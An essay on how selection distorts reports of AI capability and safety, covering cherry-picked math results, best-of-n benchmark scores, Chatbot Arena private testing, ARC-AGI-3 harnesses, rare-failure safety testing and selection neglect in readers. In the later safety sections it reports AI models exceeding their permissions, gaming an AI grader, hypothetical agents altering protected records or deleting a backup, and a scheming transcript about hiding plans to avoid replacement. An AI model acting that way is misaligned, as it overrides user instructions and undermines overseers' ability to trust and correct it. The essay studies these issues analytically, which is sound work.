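A list of solved problems is also a demonstration chosen by the developer. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced "a selection of ten results" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. It published a Lean proof of each, so any failures left off the list don't affect whether the results are true. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, but it didn't disclose how many other problems the model had tried. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out this omission the same day, but took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem.

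The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a lecture that year that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". So that failures would be counted too, Bloom selected 68 of Paul Erdős's open questions in advance, all conjectures whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

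The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. It succeeded on one conjecture in all six attempts and on another in all four, but on two others in only one attempt out of three. It failed in all 172 attempts at another 56 conjectures. If each attempt had had a 3% chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about once in 200 times. The showcase calculation applies to tasks that a model can sometimes do, but GPT-6 Astra's chance of solving many of these conjectures may have been close to zero.

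A list of successes can leave out most of the cost of a search. The cheapest successful attempts at the five solved conjectures cost about $1,600 in total, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. An announcement that gave only the first figure would be accurate about the successful attempts but would understate the cost of the search by a factor of more than 130. OpenAI's $2,000 figure may also cover only successful attempts.

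Several other projects have disclosed how many problems they tried. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, though some of the conjectures may matter little to mathematicians. AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-search agent from Google DeepMind, had already tried the same set. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten problems in a challenge set by outside mathematicians. At least five attempts were probably correct, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

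| System and problems | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Bloom's selection, one attempt each | 68 | 2 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Bloom's selection, all attempts | 68 | 5 (7%) |
| GPT-5.5, Bloom's selection, one attempt each | 68 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, number-sequence conjectures | 492 | 26% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, number-sequence conjectures | 492 | 44 (9%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus, statements of Erdős problems | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
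| OpenAI's internal model, First Proof | 10 | at least 5, probably |

GPT-5.5 solved about a quarter of the problems in one set and none in another, even though it had a larger budget per problem on the second. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the problems. The number of successes also depends on what is counted. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine Erdős statements came from seven problems, and that AlphaProof Nexus had unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

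Calculating a success rate requires the number of problems attempted, which may differ from the total reported beside a list of successes. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model found forgotten published solutions to ten Erdős problems, at a time when a public database listed 685 as open. Dividing ten by 685 would give a success rate only if the researchers had tried all 685. A volunteer-run list of AI work on Erdős problems also lacks a count of attempts, as *From Solvers to Research* points out, and it mixes full solutions with partial and incorrect ones.

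OpenAI was more open in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model and disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the manuscripts formed 372 families of results and that about half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen. The company said almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

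There were about nine families for every hundred problems tried. This is only a rough guide to the success rate, because some results made progress on a problem without solving it, and one family might cover several problems. It is still far more informative than the August list, which didn't show how many problems were tried.

### When choosing is fair

Developers can fairly defend a demonstration as showing what is possible if the model did the task that viewers think it did and someone can check the result. The ten proofs meet both conditions, but the Upwork video fails the first because Devin did a different job from the one in the advertisement. A rare success can also be useful in practice when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 58 failed attempts and keep the 59th, but a family using a model to book a holiday can't afford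 58 wrong bookings.

Even if viewers expect selection, as they do in a film trailer, they don't know how much to discount what they see. Six good clips could come from seven attempts or six hundred. Readers of the GPT-2 samples could hardly have guessed from the writing alone which had taken one try and which had taken 25. A viewer who allowed for failed takes still wouldn't have guessed that Gemini was answering typed prompts.

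Choosing what to keep is part of creative work. TechRadar defended *Air Head* as an impressive film despite the retouching, and Shy Kids had said in a behind-the-scenes video that it took "human hands". The audience can judge the film without knowing how many clips the team threw away, but a studio deciding whether to use Sora needs that information because it will have to pay for the unused clips and the repairs. Cederberg's estimate that Sora produced a requested camera pan about six times in ten would be more useful to that studio than a second finished film.

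## Selection in benchmark scores and safety tests

Developers can choose which benchmark score to publish, although a score should be harder to stage than a video because it counts failures as well as successes. If an AI travel agent books 60 of 100 test trips correctly, its developer has to count the 40 failures and report 60%. But the developer may have run the whole test five times, tried eight prompts and compared three versions of the model before choosing that score.

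Selection can enter a score at six points, and a customer gets the benefit of some of these choices but not others.

| What the developer chooses | Example | Does the customer benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question | A trip counts as booked if any of four attempts is right | Only by paying for four attempts and recognising the right one |
| Vote or reranking | The program draws 64 answers and submits the most common | Only if the product also draws 64 |
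| Run | The developer takes the whole test five times and reports the best result | No |
| Prompt, scaffold and settings | The agent keeps its reasoning from one step to the next | Yes, if the product works the same way |
| Model version | The developer tests ten versions and publishes the top score | Mostly, if that version is the one on sale |
| Benchmarks | The launch page shows 9 tests out of 20 | Only if the customer's work resembles those nine |

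Picking the best of several runs raises a model's score only through luck. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. Its score then varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best of five runs averages 62.5%. Another run would still score 60% on average. A better prompt, by contrast, also improves the model's performance after the test, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring of eight prompts will still overestimate how good it is.

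### One attempt against several

A model with a 50% chance of solving each task in a test will average 94% if it gets four independent attempts at each task and only one has to succeed. A chart comparing this with its single-attempt score would show a 44-point gap, even though both scores come from the same model.

Model launches still include scores of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do, as Willison noted. If the attempts were independent, Astra's average success rate on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 70%, if every task was equally hard, to 99.2%, if it always solved the same tasks. A rival that scored 85% on single attempts could therefore be better or worse than Astra.

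In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 reasoning models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics competition. The top Grok scores measured the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples, while o3-mini-high's score measured the accuracy of single answers. On single attempts, o3-mini-high was ahead. OpenAI employees complained that the chart left out their model's score under the same voting method. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

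Developers can avoid overstating what a model does in one attempt by reporting its scores with and without selection. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model repaired 72.7% of a set of real software faults in one attempt, and 80.2% when it made several attempts in parallel and a scoring model chose among them. A customer whose software makes one attempt should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

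### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. On the Arena's scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

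In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the Arena let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Amazon also tested many private versions, while the start-up Reka tested one and university laboratories tested none.

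The researchers inferred that only some developers knew about the option. The paper discloses that they had an interest in the matter, since several of them worked for Cohere, which had submitted models to the Arena and suspected that the site was showing Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also points to how quickly the top-ranked model changed. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model on 21 November. Since developing a new model takes longer than a week, Singh and colleagues thought Google had probably been testing several at once. This is weaker evidence than the count of private versions, because two releases planned months apart could also have landed in the same week.

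### Why identical models get different scores

An Arena score depends partly on chance, including which users voted and which prompts they typed, so the highest score among several versions of a model is too high on average, as is a best-of-n winner's score. Singh and colleagues show that this happens even if the versions are identical, as long as their scores vary.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested this selection effect on the live Chatbot Arena site in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, so a 17-point gap would not be unusual, but a developer allowed to choose would have published the higher score.

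The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had done well on different internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap this wide only about 3% of the time. However, the paper describes the two figures as the "extreme ends" of the versions' scores, so the usual gap may have been narrower.

For larger numbers of versions, the paper relies on simulation and reports two inconsistent results. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the fuller description gives a gain of about 50 from testing twenty. These can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions can only raise the expected best score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first gain requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27.

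The live experiment helps show which figure is more plausible. If the 21-point margins are 95% intervals, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points, roughly what 1,000 votes between evenly matched models would produce. The table shows the average gain from choosing the top score among identical copies, and among versions whose true strengths also vary, with an illustrative standard deviation of 25 points.

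| Versions tested | Gain with identical copies | Gain with different versions | Part of the second gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 17 | 42 | 35 |
| 27 | 22 | 55 | 46 |

With twenty different versions, the gain would be 51 points, close to the lower of the paper's two results. The versions would have to differ far more than this for ten of them to produce a gain of 100 points.

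The gain from identical copies is entirely illusory, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. Ten times as many votes would cut it from 17 points to about 5. Most of the gain from different versions is real, because the developer has found a stronger one. If the Arena then scored the winner of ten versions only on new votes, its score would fall by about 7 points but remain 35 points above the average version's.

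Singh and colleagues also simulate a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test many versions. Suppose the first family averages 1,200 points and the second 1,220. The best of ten versions from the first would score about 1,242 and have a true strength of about 1,235. It would deserve to rank above an average model from the second family, but a reader would be wrong to infer that the first developer builds better models in general.

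The Arena's organisers denied that the practice was unfair. They said they invited every developer to submit more models, and that one developer's decision to run more tests didn't mean the site had treated another badly. This answers the complaint only if every developer knew that private testing was available. Even then, a reader who sees a single published score can't tell whether it was the only one or the best of 27.

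Private testing has another effect that new votes can't remove. Every contest gives the developer a real user's prompt, so a developer who tests more versions collects more prompts. In the researchers' own tests, going from one version to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks benefited little. A developer may therefore get better at pleasing Arena voters without getting much better at anything else, and the "real" part of the gain in the table is real only in this narrow sense.

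Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the model version scored on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use. They want the Arena to permanently publish every private result and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The setup around a model can matter much more than luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many levels players complete and how many actions they use compared with humans.

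ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% on this test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026. The same model scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The two setups differ in what information the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

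OpenAI had argued in July for a change to the setup that ARC Prize was using, when GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two handicaps in that setup. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its past moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

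OpenAI defended the new settings by saying that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex already used them. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. Both positions are reasonable, since a ChatGPT customer wants to know what the model can do as OpenAI sells it, while someone comparing companies wants to know how much of a lead comes from the model and how much from the software around it. But even a common setup isn't entirely neutral, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning is removed.

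ARC Prize now reports both. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the September launch, gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of the six adapter scores and is only 1.6 points above their average. On the standard setup, the best score is 18 points above the average, so a reader needs to know the effort level as well as the setup. The adapter's best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, so its higher score did not come from more computation, unlike a score that rises because the model gets more attempts.

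The human baseline involves selection too. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. That probably makes people look more efficient than they were, which would make Astra's lead more impressive.

ARC Prize ran Astra in a third setup, where the model could write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. Since the human players had no such tools, ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

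OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to how OpenAI used that figure, but also pointed out that ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day, so anyone who looked beyond OpenAI's page could easily discover the selection.

Comparisons across time are easier to get wrong. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 in September, a very large improvement in under two months. But ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78% and without naming the setup, so a reader would take the gain to be 92 points instead of 55. The other 37 points come from the adapter.

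Changing the setup can also reverse a ranking.

| Model | Highest listed score | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The three models score within three points of each other when run with their developers' own software, but more than thirty points apart in the standard setup. The standard setup is therefore more a measure of which model works best with little help. This test gives a company that plans to use a model with its developer's own software little reason to prefer one of the three.

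### Which benchmarks appear on the launch page

A developer that runs one attempt per question with the standard setup can still choose which tests to show. Suppose two companies' models are equally good overall, and each leads on a given benchmark half the time by chance. After 20 benchmarks, each company has a 75% chance of at least nine wins, enough to publish nine charts that all show its model in first place.

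OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 with charts for nine benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such charts "as always somewhat selected". In most of the nine, Anthropic's best models reached similar top scores, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at far lower cost. The first chart, which was the most extreme, showed the cost of Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting, which Mowshowitz saw no good reason to use. Such a chart can mislead even when every point is accurate, if the competitor's customers would normally choose another setting.

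Independent tests partly solve this problem because the developer doesn't decide which ones to publish. On the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting and tied with its competitors one setting lower. But there are many independent tests, and a developer can still quote the most flattering ones.

### Worst cases and typical conduct

A developer can get a higher capability score by making many attempts and showing the best, but in safety tests it can get a cleaner record by making few attempts, because a rare failure will then probably not turn up.

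Suppose the letting agency's coding agent is told to leave tenants' records alone but changes them in one run out of a thousand. A test of 20 runs would miss the problem 98% of the time, while a test of 3,000 runs would catch it at least once 95% of the time. A developer that tests the same agent more thoroughly may therefore end up with a worse-looking report.

Which result the agency should use depends on what it wants to know. If it is deciding whether the agent needs a technical lock on the records, it should ask for many runs and look at the most harmful one, because a single real violation shows that the agent is capable of one. If it wants to know how often to expect violations in an ordinary month, it needs the rate over all runs. Reporting the worst of 3,000 runs as typical behaviour would be as misleading as reporting a 99.9% success rate as proof that the agent never touches the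 records.

Repeated attempts can produce unsafe output that a single attempt would not, so a test with one answer per prompt is a poor guide to what a persistent user could obtain. Testers comparing the worst results from two models need to give both the same number of attempts. Otherwise the model with more attempts will tend to look more dangerous even if the two are identical, just as the developer with more private versions tends to look stronger on the Arena.

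OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports results from a test the company built to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. An incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, informed the test. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

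A few runs are enough to show that Astra did better than Sol on this test. If Astra had Sol's 48% violation rate, it would complete ten independent runs without a violation only about once in 700 attempts. Showing that Astra almost never commits a violation takes many more runs. If a test finds no violations in n independent runs, the highest violation rate still reasonably compatible with that result (the 95% upper limit) is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

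| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible rate | Violations in a million similar tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. They apply only to tasks like those in the test.

A model's result on one safety test may be a poor guide to its result on another. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 37.6% on the alignment part of its GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best of 9.3%, held by Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz quotes this result but thought the model seemed "pretty misaligned", because it often strayed from what users had asked for and appeared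 to aim at whatever an AI grader would reward. Asking before acting on patient records and sticking to a user's request are different behaviors, so both observations could be correct. A company that published only the benchmark score would leave out how often the model strayed from requests.

### From test runs to millions of users

The figures in the last table apply only if every task carries the same risk. A model may instead behave well on nearly every prompt and badly on a few, which makes rare failures even harder to find. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes the coding agent change the records half the time. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of including none of these prompts. Running each of the 1,000 prompts a hundred times wouldn't make the test more likely to include one. After release, ten million prompts would include about a hundred dangerous ones and lead to about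 fifty violations.

Testers need more prompts as well as more runs of each. With a fixed number of runs, testing many different prompts once each gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. Testing a few prompts many times each shows how much the risk varies among those few.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast rare behaviours from a small set of test prompts. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it was too low for the behaviour to appear in a handful of samples. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as the number of prompts increased, and projected the trend to the much larger number that a released model would receive. Their forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, so a test of a thousand prompts could help predict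 the model's behaviour over a million.

The method estimates how bad the worst prompt should be for a given number of prompts, rather than treating that prompt as an accident or as typical. But it can only project a trend that is visible in the test. If users do something after release that none of the test prompts resemble, such as giving the agent access to a new kind of database, the highest risks may come from that new use and be much greater than the forecast.

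### Reading too much into one transcript

A single transcript often gets more attention than any of these rates. In a typical case, researchers run a model 1,000 times in a scenario where it might want to avoid being replaced, and in one run it writes that it should hide its plans. A screenshot of that passage spreads far more widely than a table of the other 999 runs.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised this way of studying AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of those researchers were deeply impressed by single events, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. Without a full record of what Washoe signed at other times, nobody could tell whether she had invented a name for the swan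 or had signed about the water and then about a bird. Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research relied too heavily on such anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and too readily described models in terms of human motives.

The likelihood ratio shows how much a chosen transcript can mislead. Suppose a model with a hidden goal would write something sinister in 2% of runs, and a model without one in 0.2%, perhaps because the scenario reads like a thriller and the model plays along.

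- One random transcript that turns out to be sinister has a ratio of 10.
- The most sinister of 1,000 transcripts has a ratio of only 1.16, because even the model without a hidden goal would produce at least one 86% of the time.
- If the researchers report that 20 of the 1,000 were sinister, the ratio is over a trillion to 1, assuming that the runs are independent and the two rates are right.
- If they report that only two were, the evidence points strongly against a hidden goal, even though one of the two may be the same transcript that looked so alarming by itself.

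Selecting the worst run is the right method for showing what a system can do. If an agent really deleted a backup after its user had told it not to, one run is enough to prove that it can, and the backup is gone whatever the motive. Even a rate of 0.2% would lead to about 2,000 incidents if the agent handled a million such tasks.

The criticism is much stronger when the claim is about why the model deleted the backup. A thousand more runs of the same scenario would show how often it does so, but they wouldn't distinguish a wish to avoid replacement from a misreading of the instructions. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the supposed cause and count again, for instance by removing every mention of replacement. If the model deletes the backup just as often, that wish isn't the explanation.

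## Whether readers allow for attempts they cannot see

A landlord who receives one forwarded "yes", and knows that the tenant was willing to ask five times, should put the chance that the clause is invalid at 55% instead of 73%. Few people would do that calculation, and experiments in economics suggest that many don't lower their confidence by even roughly the right amount. They judge from the evidence they see as if nothing had been left out, an error known as selection neglect.

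### Estimating an average when some numbers are missing

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this with a task that has a single best answer. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn earned more the closer their estimates were to the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more numbers, favoring those on the side the participant had guessed. Someone who had guessed "above" saw every remaining number over 100. If there were fewer than three of these, the computer added lower numbers to bring the total shown at this stage to three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before they started.

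In one task, people estimated the average of six numbers. Those who had guessed "above" saw only four of them, 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Both missing numbers had to be under 100, because otherwise the computer would have shown them. Numbers under 100 averaged 70 in this task, so the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6, or 110. A control group of 38 people, who also saw a 70 for each missing number, gave an average estimate of 109.8. The 74 people who had to allow for the missing numbers themselves gave an average estimate of 119.4, about halfway between 110 and the 130 they would have given if they had ignored those numbers.

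Over all eight tasks, the average error was also about half of what complete neglect would produce. But few people consistently corrected by half. Enke classified 224 participants in three versions of the task by their most common kind of answer. About a third corrected almost fully, and 51 participants (23%) ignored the missing numbers altogether. The rest fell in between, and their errors often varied from one task to the next. In a group of landlords with the same habits, some would put the clause at 55% and others at 73%.

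People might neglect selection because the correction is too hard or because they never think of it. Most of Enke's participants could do the hard part. Asked for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, nearly 80% gave the right answer. Several further versions of the task, with 72 to 75 people in each, point the same way:

- When the only possible numbers were 70 and 130, the average error fell to 13% of complete neglect. It was much higher when the numbers over 100 were awkward ones such as 104 and 136, although a missing number was always 70 in both versions for anyone who had guessed "above".
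- With two awkward numbers to average instead of six, the error was 22% of complete neglect.
- A hint to "also pay attention" to the numbers that the computer didn't show cut the average error from 50% to 30% of complete neglect, and the median from 50% to 10%.
- When the computer picked the visible numbers at random, so that there was no selection to correct for, many people still averaged what they saw and forgot what they knew about the rest.

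Feedback didn't help. One group did six practice tasks and learned the true average and their earnings after each pair, but still neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else.

Enke concludes that for many people the unseen numbers don't come to mind, and that this happens more often when the visible ones take more effort to process. The hint didn't remove the error, so some people probably also struggled to make the correction. A long chatbot answer about tenancy law takes more effort than four numbers, and it comes without the rule or the count of missing items that Enke's participants had. Both differences should make neglect worse outside the laboratory. On the other hand, a landlord has good reason to suspect that a tenant is being misleading, while Enke's participants had no such reason to distrust the computer.

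### When the sender has something to gain

Degan, Li and Xie (2019) added a sender with a motive in a laboratory game based on the work of Di Tillio and colleagues. One player, the researcher, wants approval from another, the evaluator. According to Christopher Cotton's (2017) discussion of the experiment, the researcher draws one piece of evidence and either reports it or draws a second piece to report instead. When the evidence is yes-or-no, the researcher is in the same position as a tenant who can press "regenerate" once.

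In theory, researchers will report a good first draw and replace a bad one, and evaluators will allow for this. The researchers behaved as predicted, but the evaluators deviated significantly from the prediction.

The gains and losses suggest that evaluators may not have discounted good reports enough. If they had corrected fully, the option to draw again would sometimes have hurt researchers, because a good report would no longer have been convincing enough to win approval. In the experiment, researchers always benefited from the option. Evaluators were aware of the problem, though, since their behaviour mostly changed in the predicted direction when the conditions of the game changed. Those who leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral gained from the researcher's freedom to redraw, as the theory predicts, while those who leaned against approval lost.

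In that game the receiver always got a report. If a sender stays silent instead, a careful receiver should assume the worst. If customers treat a restaurant that hides its hygiene grade as average, every restaurant with a below-average grade will hide it. Customers who realise this will expect less of restaurants that hide their grades, and the best of those will gain by posting them. If everyone reasons this way to the end, only the worst restaurants will hide their grades.

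In a simple game between senders and receivers, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*) found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers didn't fully account for this and judged silent senders too favourably unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient.

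The role that Jin and colleagues give to feedback is hard to reconcile with Enke's result, where three rounds of it made no difference. The tasks differ in many ways, and one that may matter is how easily a player can trace a loss to its cause. A receiver who trusts a silent sender and loses money can blame the silence, while someone whose estimate was ten points too high may put the error down to bad luck. The landlord is worse off than either, because nothing in a forwarded yes shows that four noes were left out, and months may pass before anyone learns whether the clause was valid.

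### What changes when readers see several answers

Language model researchers have mostly tested what happens when readers can see some of the other attempts. Their experiments show how people use the evidence that selection usually hides, but they don't measure how much people discount a single selected answer.

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave a first answer, then read one, two or three passages that an AI assistant had supposedly written for them. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others wrongly named Germany. The researchers took one passage of each kind from ChatGPT, then edited and paraphrased them so that the passages differed mainly in the country they named. Participants then answered three questions on the topic, including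 the original one, and rated the AI's ability.

In Lee and colleagues' study, people who saw conflicting passages rated the AI lower. Their comprehension scores were similar to everyone else's before the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first. After that adjustment, conflict between two passages raised comprehension slightly, by about 0.11 standard deviations, and conflict among three had no significant effect.

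The study also records how many people dropped their first answer to follow the AI. The table covers only those whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of the passages.

| Passages | Followed a correct AI answer | Followed a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

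When all the passages agreed on a wrong answer, 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer gave it up. One dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong, so it seems to have made them more cautious without helping them tell which answer was right. Some avoided a mistake as a result, while others kept the wrong answer they had started with. These small groups answered only one question, so the comparison could have missed modest differences between the columns.

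Lee and colleagues resampled their data to imitate AI models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Reading two AI-generated passages instead of one improved comprehension at every accuracy level, but reading three reduced it unless accuracy was close to 100%.

### Contradictions as a warning

Readers can also notice a contradiction within one answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong. Some included an explanation, some links to sources, some both, and some neither.

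Without links, adding an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with Theta from 67% to 78% when it was right and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. Without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

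Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The contradictions also revealed the right answer to anyone who noticed them. In the Brazil example, 213 million is about half of 430 million.

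Contradictions matter more to people who can't check an answer themselves. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) studied 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly use AI to describe pictures. Participants tried to pick out unreliable claims about each of nine images. They got either one description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), or a summary of the nine that showed where they agreed and disagreed.

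| | One description | List of nine | Digest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags on factual claims, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

False alarms rose along with correct flags, but they didn't become a larger share of all flags. About 78% of the factual flags were correct with one description, 80% with the list and 88% with the digest. This is better than with the Nobel passages, where disagreement made people doubt right and wrong answers equally. A picture description contains many separate claims, so readers can use disagreement to tell which ones to doubt.

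The increase in correct flags overstates the benefit somewhat, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one, and because Chen and colleagues chose images the models were likely to disagree about. But people also changed how they looked for errors. With a single description, they mostly complained of missing detail. One participant thought a description of a chart was very reliable because it never hedged, though it was among those with the most factual errors. With nine descriptions, about 95% of flags were based on a difference between them. Relying on differences sometimes misled people. One participant flagged a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

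### Variety read as knowledge and agreement read as proof

Disagreement among a model's answers can warn readers only if they take it as a warning. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, GPT-4's answers to a single question. Each person saw one answer on one screen, ten on another, and ten more on a third, where colours marked similar passages. After each screen, they filled in questionnaires about their trust in the AI, their mental workload and how human the AI seemed. The number of answers had no significant effect on any of these.

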